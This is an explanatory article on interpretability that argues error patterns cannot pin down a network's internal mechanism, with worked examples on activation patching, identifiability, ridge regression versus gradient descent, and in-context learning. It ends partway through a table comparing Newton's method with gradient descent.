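# Why Error Patterns Alone Do Not Reveal How a Neural Network Computes

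## What error patterns and interventions each measure

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, so no programmer wrote the procedure the network follows, and researchers have to work it out afterwards. They can give the network inputs and study its answers, especially the wrong ones. They can also change some of the network's internal activity and observe the effect on the output.

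Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked how often the word appeared. The model answered "8". One possible explanation is that the model never forms a correct count and "8" is something like a guess. Another is that it does form the count of ten, but a late layer overwrites it before the model answers. These explanations can't both be true of the same run, and they call for different repairs. The first calls for better training or a better architecture, and the second for finding the part that overwrites the count. The answer "8" is consistent with both explanations, and Venkatesh bases the argument for overwriting on measurements inside the network.

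### Describing the errors

A network's error signature is the systematic pattern in which inputs it gets wrong and in the direction, size and variability of its errors. Researchers record this signature at different levels of detail, and the level they choose matters a lot.

Average accuracy is the coarsest measure. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts, each asking how many items were in a list of 3 to 15. Two of the models had nearly the same accuracy on lists of common words. Llama 3.1-70B was right 43% of the time, and R1-Distill, a Qwen model retrained on the output of a DeepSeek reasoning model, was right 45% of the time.

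R1-Distill and Llama no longer look similar when their accuracy is split by even and odd list lengths. R1-Distill was 39 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 or 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 or 15, while Llama was 24 points more accurate on the odd-length lists.

The finest level is the full distribution of responses to each input: every answer the network gives, and how often. Two networks can fail equally often and differ completely here. When *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a 2026 paper on counting letters in words, compared models that all scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, the Gemma and Qwen models turned out to answer "1" nearly every time, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Repeated questioning adds information about variability. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe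 an experiment in which GPT-4 estimated the probability of the same event many times over. Its estimates varied most for events it rated as middling and least for those it rated near 0 or 1. (Ait Hou and colleagues always took the model's top-ranked next word, which gives one answer per prompt, so their distributions pool over different lists and can't show this kind of variation.)

Comparing errors at different levels can lead to different conclusions about which systems are alike. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared two types of image classifier with people. The transformer was closer to humans in which categories it misclassified, but the convolutional network was closer in what it mistook the images for.

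### Function, algorithm and mechanism

Error patterns describe the function a network computes, meaning its mapping from inputs to outputs, including wrong outputs. An algorithm is the procedure for getting from input to output, described without specifying which parts of the network carry it out. A mechanism is the series of causal steps inside the network that turn an input into an output, so a claim about mechanism has to identify the components that carry out those steps.

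*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses quicksort and mergesort to illustrate how different algorithms can compute the same function. Quicksort picks an element and splits the rest into smaller and larger ones, while mergesort sorts two halves and then merges them. Both produce the same sorted list, so nobody could tell from the output which one was used. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that similar errors are a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to share a strategy.

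Many researchers use the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed: computational, algorithmic and implementation. Ku and colleagues place the analysis of systematic errors at the algorithmic level and activation patching at the implementation level. Marr's computational level concerns the problem to solve and its ideal solution. This differs slightly from the function in the sense used here, because a network that counts ten apples as eight computes a function that departs from the ideal.

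### Probe, ablation and patch on one tiny network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. A version small enough to work through by hand has three hidden units, which hold numbers that the network computes between input and output:

- *h*₁ = *x* + *y*
- *h*₂ = *x* + *y* + *z*
- *h*₃ = *z*

Now take two networks that share these units and differ only in what the output reads. The stepwise network outputs *h*₁ + *h*₃: it adds the first two digits and then adds the third. The direct network outputs *h*₂ and makes no use of the other units. On the input (1, 2, 3) the hidden units hold 3, 6 and 3, and both networks output 6. They agree on all 1,000 possible inputs. (Subtract 1 from both outputs and they also share every mistake.)

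A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, which are the values its units take during a run. A probe trained to read *x* + *y* from *h*₁ will be perfectly accurate in both networks, because *h*₁ is *x* + *y*. But in the direct network nothing downstream depends on *h*₁, so the probe shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could decode the word they spell from the ripples, but that would be no reason to think the pond represents the word.

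Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a network's activity to see what changes in the output. Setting *h*₁ to zero makes the stepwise network output 3 instead of 6, while the direct network still outputs 6, so only the stepwise network's output depends on *h*₁. Ablation reveals less about what *h*₁ carries, because losing any useful content would change the output. Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the unit's average over a dataset, because zero has no special meaning in most networks.

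Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces activations in one run with those from another. The experimenter alters the base run (or "destination") using activations from the donor run (or "source"). Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the donor input is (4, 5, 6), for which *h*₁ is 9. When the experimenter copies that 9 into the base run, the stepwise network outputs 9 + 3 = 12. This is what should happen if *h*₁ holds the sum of the first two digits and the network then adds the third, since the 9 is 4 + 5 from the donor and the 3 comes from the base. The direct network still outputs 6.

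| Operation on the base run (1, 2, 3) | Stepwise network | Direct network |
|---|---|---|
| None | outputs 6 | outputs 6 |
| Probe *h*₁ for *x* + *y* | reads 3 | reads 3 |
| Set *h*₁ to zero | outputs 3 | outputs 6 |
| Patch *h*₁ from donor (4, 5, 6) | outputs 12 | outputs 6 |
| Patch *h*₂ from donor (4, 5, 6) | outputs 6 | outputs 15 |

One matching patch could be luck, so Geiger, Lu and colleagues require the match to hold for every pairing of base and donor inputs (a million pairs here), and for the unit that holds *z* as well. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) generalize this into an account of when a system implements an algorithm. There must be a translation from the system's internal states to the algorithm's variables such that changing something in the system and running it forward gives the same result, after translation,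 as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Getting the outputs right is a much weaker condition because it covers only changes to the input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a one-layer network for logical "and" that behaves correctly but fails the patching test for the intended algorithm until a further training update aimed at that test.

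### How far a patch moves a language model

A language model outputs a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a higher logit means a higher probability. Patching works as before, and the choice of donor prompt determines what the experiment tests. For the base prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same sentence locates the parts that store the language. An ablation might disturb both at once.

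The direction of patching also affects what it tests. Copying activations from a run with the right behaviour into a run without it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. Patching also has other weaknesses that become important when the candidate mechanisms are complicated.

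The effect of a patch is usually partial, so researchers need a scale. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, which is the logit of the donor run's answer minus the logit of the base run's answer. Write this as *LD*. The normalised version expresses the patch's effect as a fraction of the distance between the two unpatched runs:

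$$\text{normalised logit difference} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patched run favours the donor's answer no more than the base run did, and 1 means it favours that answer as much as the donor run did.

Suppose the donor prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the base prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with these invented logits:

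| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | *LD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Donor | 16 | 11 | +5 |
| Patched | 12 | 13 | −1 |

The score is (−1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 2/8 = 0.25, so the patch moved the output a quarter of the way towards the donor's answer. The model would still output "Rome", so an experimenter who only counted changed answers would have recorded no effect. This is a large part of why Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a continuous measure.

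A patch that left the "Paris" logit at 10 and lowered the "Rome" logit to 11 would also score 0.25, but it might only have damaged the model's original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) also notes that scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and that the formula works only if the run with the correct behaviour favours the correct answer more than the other run does. When the model errs, this condition can fail, which makes the denominator negative and gives a higher score to a patch that makes the mistake worse. The paper fixes this by taking the absolute value of the denominator. Anyone using patching to study errors rather than successes will run into this problem fairly often.

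### Why mistakes look like good clues

Patching is much more direct, but researchers still study errors, partly because the weights of many leading models are not public and outsiders can study only their behaviour. There is also a decent argument that errors are informative.

A specific mistake is consistent with fewer algorithms than a correct answer, which any competent algorithm will produce. Any procedure that can count will return 10 for ten apples, so that answer doesn't distinguish between such procedures. For the same reason, accurate systems often agree. If two classifiers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the formula that Geirhos and colleagues use for chance agreement implies that both will be right on 81% of trials and both wrong on 1%. They will therefore match on 82% of trials even if they have nothing in common except competence.

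A system departs from optimal inference when its answer differs from the one that probability theory prescribes given the evidence and reasonable prior beliefs. Researchers study these departures because they may reflect the shortcut that produced them, whereas the optimal answer is the same however a system arrives at it. Ku and colleagues recommend using departures to identify behaviour that needs explaining at another level, and they point to resource-rational analysis, a research programme in cognitive science that proposes candidate algorithms on this basis.

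A mistake helps distinguish between two accounts of how a network computes only to the extent that they give it different probabilities. Suppose one account gives the wrong answer "8" a 60% chance and another gives it 5%. Seeing an "8" then favours the first account by twelve to one. If both give it 60%, seeing an "8" favours neither, however strange and specific the answer is.

Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, asked to count letters, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. This is good evidence that a number's frequency affects the answer, but much weaker evidence about how. Such a gap would appear if the model counted roughly and leaned towards common numbers, or if it counted exactly but a preference for common numbers sometimes overrode the count late in the computation.

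### Identifiability

Candidate mechanisms are the rival explanations that an experiment is meant to choose between. Identifiability means that only one candidate fits the stated data and assumptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks: a method fails to identify an explanation if its criteria accept two that conflict. The two may propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

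*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026), a paper on medical records, uses a general definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, under which an answer is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observations agree on it. A single pair that disagrees is therefore enough to refute identifiability. The stepwise and direct networks are such a pair when the data consist of inputs and outputs. If the data also include one patch at *h*₁, the two networks no longer produce the same observations. Identifiability thus depends on the kind of data and on the list of candidates, and adding a third network could make the answer ambiguous again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the problem as a basic limit on methods that look only at behaviour, and finds a related one for interventions, since large networks often contain several pathways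 that are each enough to produce the same output.

Errors are still useful as tests. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* stresses that data may be able to refute a hypothesis without ever being able to confirm it, and the ten apples example illustrates this. If Llama-3.2-1B had answered "10", the claim that a late layer replaces the count with 8 on that prompt would have been false. Its actual answer, "8", is consistent with that claim, but also with the claim that the model never had a correct count.

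## Why different algorithms can make the same errors

Two algorithms can share an error signature for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The stepwise and direct networks for adding three digits give the same output on every possible input, so no list of their answers can distinguish them. Other algorithms differ on some inputs, but researchers have tested only inputs on which the algorithms agree. The researchers then need a discriminating input, which is one on which the candidate algorithms would give different outputs. Sometimes the algorithms differ on the tested inputs, but the researchers reported a summary (usually an average) that hides the difference. In that case, a finer analysis of the existing data may be enough to tell the algorithms apart.

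It is often hard to tell whether two algorithms agree on every possible input or only on the ones tested. The digit networks have only 1,000 possible inputs, so anyone can check them all. For almost anything else, showing that two algorithms agree everywhere takes a mathematical proof.

### Arguing from a match

If a network makes the errors that a mechanism predicts, that does not prove the network uses that mechanism, because a different one could produce the same errors. Inferring the mechanism from the errors alone is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. It is like concluding from a wet street that it rained, when a burst pipe could also have wet the street.

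Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this argument in research that compares neural networks with human behaviour and brain scans. They reconstruct its premise as "if the model correlates with human data, then the model does what humans do". That premise would make the argument valid, but they doubt that anyone explicitly believes it about something as complex as a brain. The defensible premise is the converse, that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. Under that premise, a correlation proves nothing about how the model works. They illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that have identical faces and both tell the time. One is clockwork and the other digital, so opening one won't show you what is inside the other.

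The defensible premise implies that if a model doesn't correlate with human data, it doesn't do what people do. Researchers count matches with human data in a model's favour, but Guest and Martin observe that they rarely count mismatches against it. For example, when changes too small for people to see make an image classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, researchers tend to conclude that the classifier needs different training or an extra component, rather than that it works differently from human vision.

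Scientists can reasonably treat a match in errors as making a mechanism more probable, without trying to deduce that the mechanism is correct. Guest and Martin themselves don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. But a match is weak evidence if rival mechanisms predict the same errors, so someone has to work out what the rivals predict. The next two examples do this for mechanisms simple enough to calculate by hand.

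### Shrunken weights in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number *y* by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. (Transformers can learn to do this from examples in a prompt, which has made it a popular test case for work on in-context learning.) The least-squares method chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights:

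$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, so the method systematically underestimates the strength of the relationship, especially when it has few examples.

A Bayesian reasoner arrives at the same weights from a different starting point. Suppose the reasoner believes beforehand that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and that each *y* contains normally distributed noise with variance σ². After seeing the examples, the most probable weights are those that minimise

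$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

Multiplying this by 2σ² gives the ridge formula with λ = σ²/τ² and doesn't change which weights minimise it. The posterior distribution (the reasoner's beliefs after seeing the data) is also normal, so its most probable value is its mean. Ridge regression therefore gives exactly the Bayesian posterior mean when the penalty equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

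The procedures can still be quite different. One program could collect all the examples and solve a single set of equations. Another could take the examples one at a time, update an estimate and a record of its uncertainty, and then discard each example. In exact arithmetic, both programs make the same predictions for every dataset and every input, including the same mistakes.

Gradient descent also produces shrunken weights if it stops early. It starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error, so after a few steps they are still short of their final values. The simplest case has one weight with a true value of 1 and no noise in the data. Define the data strength *s* as the sum of the squared inputs, so that four examples with *x* = 1 give *s* = 4. With a penalty of 1, ridge regression keeps this fraction of the true weight:

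$$\frac{s}{s+1}$$

Each step of gradient descent (on half the squared error) closes a fraction *ηs* of the remaining gap, where *η* is the learning rate. After two steps it has kept

$$1-(1-\eta s)^2$$

With a learning rate of 0.138 and four examples, the first step takes the weight from 0 to 0.552 and the second takes it to 0.80, the same weight that ridge regression gives. With the same learning rate but only one example, the two steps take the weight to 0.138 and then 0.26, while ridge regression gives 0.50.

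| Data strength *s* | Ridge, penalty 1 | Two gradient steps, rate 0.138 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 9.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An experimenter who always supplied four such examples would see the same underestimate from both. The two curves also happen to cross again near *s* = 9.5, so a second experiment at that strength would appear to confirm the match. A dataset with *s* = 1 is a discriminating input. (With several weights, the same formulas apply separately along each principal direction of the data, so one dataset with strong and weak directions can do the job.)

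Changing the learning rate does not make two-step gradient descent match ridge regression at every data strength. A rate of 0.293 gives the ridge answer of 0.50 at *s* = 1, but a weight of 0.97 instead of 0.80 at *s* = 4. However, a defender of gradient descent could propose that the procedure also shrinks the weight slightly at every step and runs for much longer. With the right amount of shrinkage, the procedure converges to the ridge answer at every data strength. The test at *s* = 1 therefore rules out two plain steps at a fixed rate, but not every form of gradient descent.

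### Two explanations of biased probability judgements

The second example comes from psychology, where researchers have argued for decades about what people's errors reveal. People tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of common ones. They also break the rules of probability, for example by rating "A and B" as more likely than A alone. Many psychologists took these errors as evidence that people use rules of thumb instead of reasoning with probabilities.

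Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people do follow probability theory but have noisy memories. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by counting how many of *m* remembered episodes contain it. Each time the person checks an episode, there is a small chance *d* of misreading it, in either direction. If the true proportion is *p*, the person correctly counts a fraction 1 − *d* of the episodes that contain the event and wrongly counts a fraction *d* of the others:

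$$\text{mean estimate} = p(1-d) + (1-p)d = (1-2d)p + d$$

With *d* = 0.1, an event with a true probability of 0.05 gets an average estimate of 0.14, and an event with a probability of 0.95 gets 0.86. Random misreading thus produces a systematic bias. When an event is rare, most episodes lack it, so many more episodes can be misread as containing it than as lacking it.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same bias without any misreading. In their model, a person recalls or imagines *N* instances and counts the number *S* in which the event happens. The person then allows for the smallness of the sample by adding *b* imaginary instances to each side. (If you have seen one throw at a coconut and it hit, the raw frequency is 1, but with *b* = 1 your estimate is a more reasonable 2/3.) This is what Bayesian reasoning recommends under a certain symmetric prior,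 which statisticians write as Beta(*b*, *b*). Since *S* averages *Np*,

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{S+b}{N+2b}, \qquad \text{mean estimate} = \frac{Np+b}{N+2b}$$

The two means coincide for every *p* when

$$d = \frac{b}{N+2b}$$

If *N* = 8 and *b* = 1, the models match when the misreading rate is 1/10, and both predict an average estimate of 0.8*p* + 0.1. The error comes from a memory fault in one model and a sensible correction in the other, but no set of average estimates for simple events could distinguish the models. Average estimates also can't determine *N* and *b* in the Bayesian sampler, since *N* = 16 and *b* = 2 give the same line.

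Costello and Watts's best evidence came from a rule of probability theory, that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. People's individual estimates were biased, but when Costello and Watts combined them in this way, the result was on average close to zero. In their model, each estimate contains the same constant *d*, which cancels because it is added twice and subtracted twice. They argued that rules of thumb would have to be precisely calibrated against one another to produce this cancellation, and I see no easy reply for someone who defends such rules.

 

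The cancellation is much weaker evidence for noise in particular, because the Bayesian sampler has the same mean and so predicts the same cancellation. Both models also predict that people's estimates for *n* mutually exclusive events will add up to more than their estimate for "any of these events", by (*n* − 1)*d* on average. To explain why people do worse on "and" and "or" judgements, the noise model adds a parameter for extra noise, and the Bayesian sampler adds one for fewer samples. Zhu and colleagues show that the same formula links these two parameters.

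The averages hide a difference in variability. In the original noisy-counting model the episodes in memory are fixed and only the misreadings are random, so the variance of the estimates is *d*(1 − *d*)/*m* for every event, however likely. In the Bayesian sampler the randomness comes from which instances come to mind, and the formula for the estimate implies a variance of

$$\frac{Np(1-p)}{(N+2b)^2}$$

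This is largest at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero for events that are impossible or certain. Setting *m* = 8 for the noisy counter gives:

| True probability | Mean estimate, both models | Standard deviation, noisy counting | Standard deviation, Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Changing *m* would change the noisy counter's standard deviation, but it would still be the same for every event. Asking the same people the same questions several times could therefore distinguish the models even though their averages agree. Their ranges also differ, because with these settings the Bayesian sampler can't produce an estimate below 0.1 or above 0.9, while the noisy counter can occasionally produce 0 or 1.

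The candidates are harder to tell apart if the list grows. Zhu and colleagues describe a version of noisy counting in which the person first draws a random sample from memory and then misreads some of it. Its variance also peaks in the middle, but it doesn't fall to zero at the ends. They report that the model that best fits the full distribution of people's answers depends on the assumed sample size.

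Conditional probabilities distinguish the two models better, because even their average estimates differ. To estimate the probability of A given B, the noisy counter divides the number of episodes read as both A and B by the number read as B, and misreadings affect both counts. The Bayesian sampler estimates conditional probabilities the same way as any others. Suppose that 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so the true probability of ice given frost is 0.8. With the settings above, the noisy counter's average estimate is about 0.43 and the Bayesian sampler's is 0.74.

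Zhu and colleagues chose their questions for this reason. Earlier studies had asked about many pairs of events, but nobody had picked the pairs to distinguish these two models. In the first experiment, 59 people estimated the chances of various kinds of weather, including two closely related pairs, "icy" with "frosty" and "normal" with "typical". Across two experiments, the Bayesian sampler captured the average judgements better than the other model.

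### Anderson's argument about mental images

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about how the mind stores mental images. Some thought it uses a picture-like format, while others thought it uses propositions, which are abstract descriptions like those that encode the meaning of sentences. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could never settle the question.

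The argument starts from the observation that a representation does nothing by itself. Behaviour depends on the representation together with the processes that use it, so a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Anderson divides a model into an encoding process *E*, which turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a process *T* that transforms representations, and a decoding process *D* that turns the result into a response. Now take a rival format and a reversible translation *f* from the first format into the second. The rival model uses these processes, reading from right to left:

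$$E^* = fE, \qquad T^* = fTf^{-1}, \qquad D^* = Df^{-1}$$

Run on a stimulus *S*, the rival gives

$$D^*T^*E^*(S) = Df^{-1}\,fTf^{-1}\,fE(S) = DTE(S)$$

Each translation is cancelled by its inverse, which leaves the original model's response. This works only if the rival format preserves every distinction that the original makes. A format that stored only a letter's name couldn't mimic one that also recorded whether the letter was mirror-reversed.

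Anderson applied this to an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. A picture model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells, rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. A propositional model stores a list of line segments with their lengths and angles, and changes the recorded orientation in equally small steps. Both models need more steps for letters that are further from upright. If each step takes the same time in both models, they predict the same response times as well as the same answers. Anderson thought it was no more arbitrary to assume that an angle changes slowly than to assume that a picture rotates slowly.

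Anderson thought that physiological data could settle the matter, but nobody had decisive data. Parsimony and efficiency might show whether the mind uses one format or several, although probably not what the formats are. Anderson advised building a model that accounts for the data and not worrying about its equivalents. Such a model can still be refuted, and refuting it also refutes every model that makes the same predictions.

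Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem didn't support these conclusions. One of the fallacies Hayes-Roth lists is the assumption that a reversible function links the corresponding states of rival theories. This limits the argument, because the construction requires such a function and nothing guarantees that any two theories psychologists care about will have one.

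Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of picture theories, objected to a different part of the argument. In *Rules and Representations*, a talk from 1988, Pylyshyn distinguished weak equivalence, in which two processes have the same input-output behaviour, from strong equivalence, in which they also go through the same cognitive steps. Psychologists want to establish strong equivalence, and Pylyshyn argued that they have evidence about it. If response time reflects the number of operations a person performs, it is evidence about the intermediate steps as well as an output to predict. Suppose two theories predict the same response times, but one calculates them from an equation and the other derives them from the number of operations. Pylyshyn expected nearly every psychologist to prefer the second theory. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* also holds that choosing between programs with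 the same behaviour requires indirect evidence about the states between input and output, and notes that Pylyshyn called the main kind "relative complexity evidence".

This reply works against a rival model that gets its timings from an equation, but less well against Anderson's letter example, where both models take the same number of steps. Timing can distinguish those two models only if researchers have independent reasons to think that one model's kind of step takes longer than the other's. Pylyshyn's argument that a claim about internal steps can be meaningful before anyone knows how to test it is stronger. Even if behaviour can't decide between two mechanisms, there may still be a fact about which one a system uses.

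Response time is of little use for studying most language models, because they run the same layers for every token, easy or hard. But if the weights are available, researchers can record and change the internal states directly, which gives them something close to the physiological evidence that Anderson lacked in 1978.

### How much evidence a trial provides

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate what an experiment can establish. Its theory concerns claims that a quantity measured on the mechanism is greater than some value *c*. An experiment is a set of allowed actions, each of which prepares the system in some state and records some of what happens next. A certificate is a rule for deciding when to assert the claim, and its error level *α* is the highest probability of asserting the claim when it is false.

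Everything then depends on how well the experiment separates the true mechanism, *θ*, from the mechanisms that would make the claim false, *θ*′. The measure is the information distance:

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term is the average log-likelihood ratio by which one trial of action *a* favours the true mechanism over a particular false one. The weights *w* are the shares of trials that the experimenter gives to each action. The formula uses the false mechanism that is hardest to distinguish from the true one, and the allocation of trials that best distinguishes the two.

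Take the two accounts of the ten-apples error that gave the answer "8" chances of 60% and 5%, and suppose that the first is true and the second is its only rival. An "8" multiplies the odds in favour of the first account by 12, and any other answer multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. The average logarithm is

$$0.6 \ln 12 + 0.4 \ln 0.42 \approx 1.15$$

so *D*\* is about 1.15 per independent trial. If both accounts give "8" a 60% chance, and the experimenter records only whether the answer was "8", then *D*\* is zero.

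When *D*\* is zero, no amount of data will certify the claim. The reason is easiest to see if some false mechanism produces exactly the same distribution of data as the true one. A certificate sees only the data, so it must assert the claim equally often in both cases. By definition it may do so with probability at most *α* when the claim is false, so it also does so with probability at most *α* when the claim is true. (The same limit applies if false mechanisms come arbitrarily close to matching the data without any of them matching exactly.)

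When *D*\* is positive, He and colleagues prove that any certificate sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least this many trials:

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

The numerator is the evidence required, and the denominator is the most evidence that a trial can be relied on to provide. For an error level of 5%, the numerator is ln 20, about 3.0. The apple example therefore needs at least 2.6 trials on average. With a *D*\* of 0.001, the minimum would be about 3,000. A suitably designed adaptive experiment approaches this minimum as *α* gets smaller, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand.

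The distance *D*\* depends on the experiment as well as on the two mechanisms being compared. If the learning rate is set so that two gradient steps match ridge regression exactly at *s* = 4, *D*\* between them is zero in an experiment that uses only datasets with *s* = 4, but becomes positive if datasets with *s* = 1 are also allowed. For ridge regression and the Bayesian posterior mean, *D*\* is zero whatever datasets the experimenter supplies, and only access to the internal steps can make it positive.

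He and colleagues construct two tiny networks to show this. The first is recurrent, meaning its units feed back into one another. Each of its four units takes input from the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The second network is a feed-forward chain, in which the first unit switches on at random half the time and each later unit correctly copies the one before it 69.7% of the time. In each network, the experimenter sets the first unit and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and unit 3 in the chain.

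The two networks' error rates match because noise weakens the signal by the same amount in each. In the recurrent network, the signal from unit 1 reaches the output through all three other units. The starting values of those units each enter the calculation twice and cancel, which leaves the value of unit 1 plus noise. Each reliability *r* can be rewritten as 2*r* − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect unit. Multiplying these values gives the combined effect of the noise. For the recurrent network, the four values are 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70, and their product is 0.155. In the chain, the signal passes through two copying steps, each with a value of 0.394, and 0.394² is also 0.155. Both networks therefore return the input value about 57.8% of the time and fail the other 42.2%.

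The claim is that the recurrent network has integrated information, a measure of how far a system's causal structure goes beyond that of its separate parts. One theory identifies this quantity with consciousness, but the argument about evidence doesn't depend on that theory. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output after two updates has a *D*\* of zero, so no number of trials can certify the claim. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

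The networks match only at this delay. After four updates the chain has lost the input, while the recurrent network still returns it 51.2% of the time. In principle, their behaviour could distinguish these two networks, but with a difference that small, it takes about 10,000 trials to favour one over the other by 20 to 1, even with perfect measurement. Changing the delay doesn't work in general, because He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward equivalent with the same input-output behaviour at any delay one chooses.

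Incomplete internal recordings can also fail to distinguish between mechanisms. When He and colleagues left one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded, mechanisms whose integrated information differed by as much as 1.13 bits produced identical data from one update to the next. With two hidden units in a five-unit network, recordings of any length revealed only the product of the two units' reliabilities (on the rescaled measure used above), so one reliable unit and one noisy unit could look the same as two moderately reliable ones. Setting one hidden unit directly, once per trial, was enough to distinguish these cases.

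## Behavioural experiments that try to tell algorithms apart

Researchers who can't record or change a network's internal activity can still choose better inputs and examine the answers more closely. Some of the most thorough attempts to identify an algorithm this way involve in-context learning, in which a network performs a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

In the standard experiment, each prompt lists several inputs *x* with their outputs *y*, then gives a new *x*. Each *y* is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*. The weights differ between prompts and never appear in them. After training on many such prompts, a transformer predicts the missing *y* accurately, so it must be doing the equivalent of estimating the weights. Many known algorithms do this, and researchers disagree about which of them, if any, the transformer has learned.

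### From matching errors to gradient descent

In 2022, gradient descent became the leading candidate for how transformers learn in context. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) recount the history in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. Akyürek and colleagues showed that a transformer's operations are enough to carry out gradient descent on a regression problem. Von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers actually learn this way, with each layer taking one gradient step. Dai and colleagues extended the idea to language tasks, where models learning from a prompt behaved much like models fine-tuned by gradient descent.

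For one very simple network, the evidence for gradient descent included the weights as well as the behaviour. Von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights that make a layer of linear attention (attention without its usual softmax function) take exactly one gradient step. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) reports that training produces weights that closely match this construction. The inference was much weaker for ordinary transformers, because showing that a transformer could run an algorithm doesn't show that it does, and good predictions don't favour gradient descent over other algorithms. If gradient descent runs for long enough, it gives the same answer as least squares, and so do several other methods.

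Fu and colleagues therefore compared how fast the candidates approach the answer. Their main rival to gradient descent was iterative Newton's method, which is easiest to follow with a single weight. As before, *s* is the sum of the squared inputs. The least-squares weight is the sum of the products *xy* divided by *s*, so the method needs the value of 1/*s*. It starts from a rough guess *M* and repeatedly improves it:

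$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - sM_k^2$$

If *r* = 1 − *sM* is the fraction by which the guess falls short, a little algebra shows that each iteration squares *r*. Gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by the same factor at every step. Suppose both methods start with half the error remaining, and gradient descent halves it each time:

| Further steps | Error left, Newton | Error left, gradient descent |
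|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.000015 | 0.031 |

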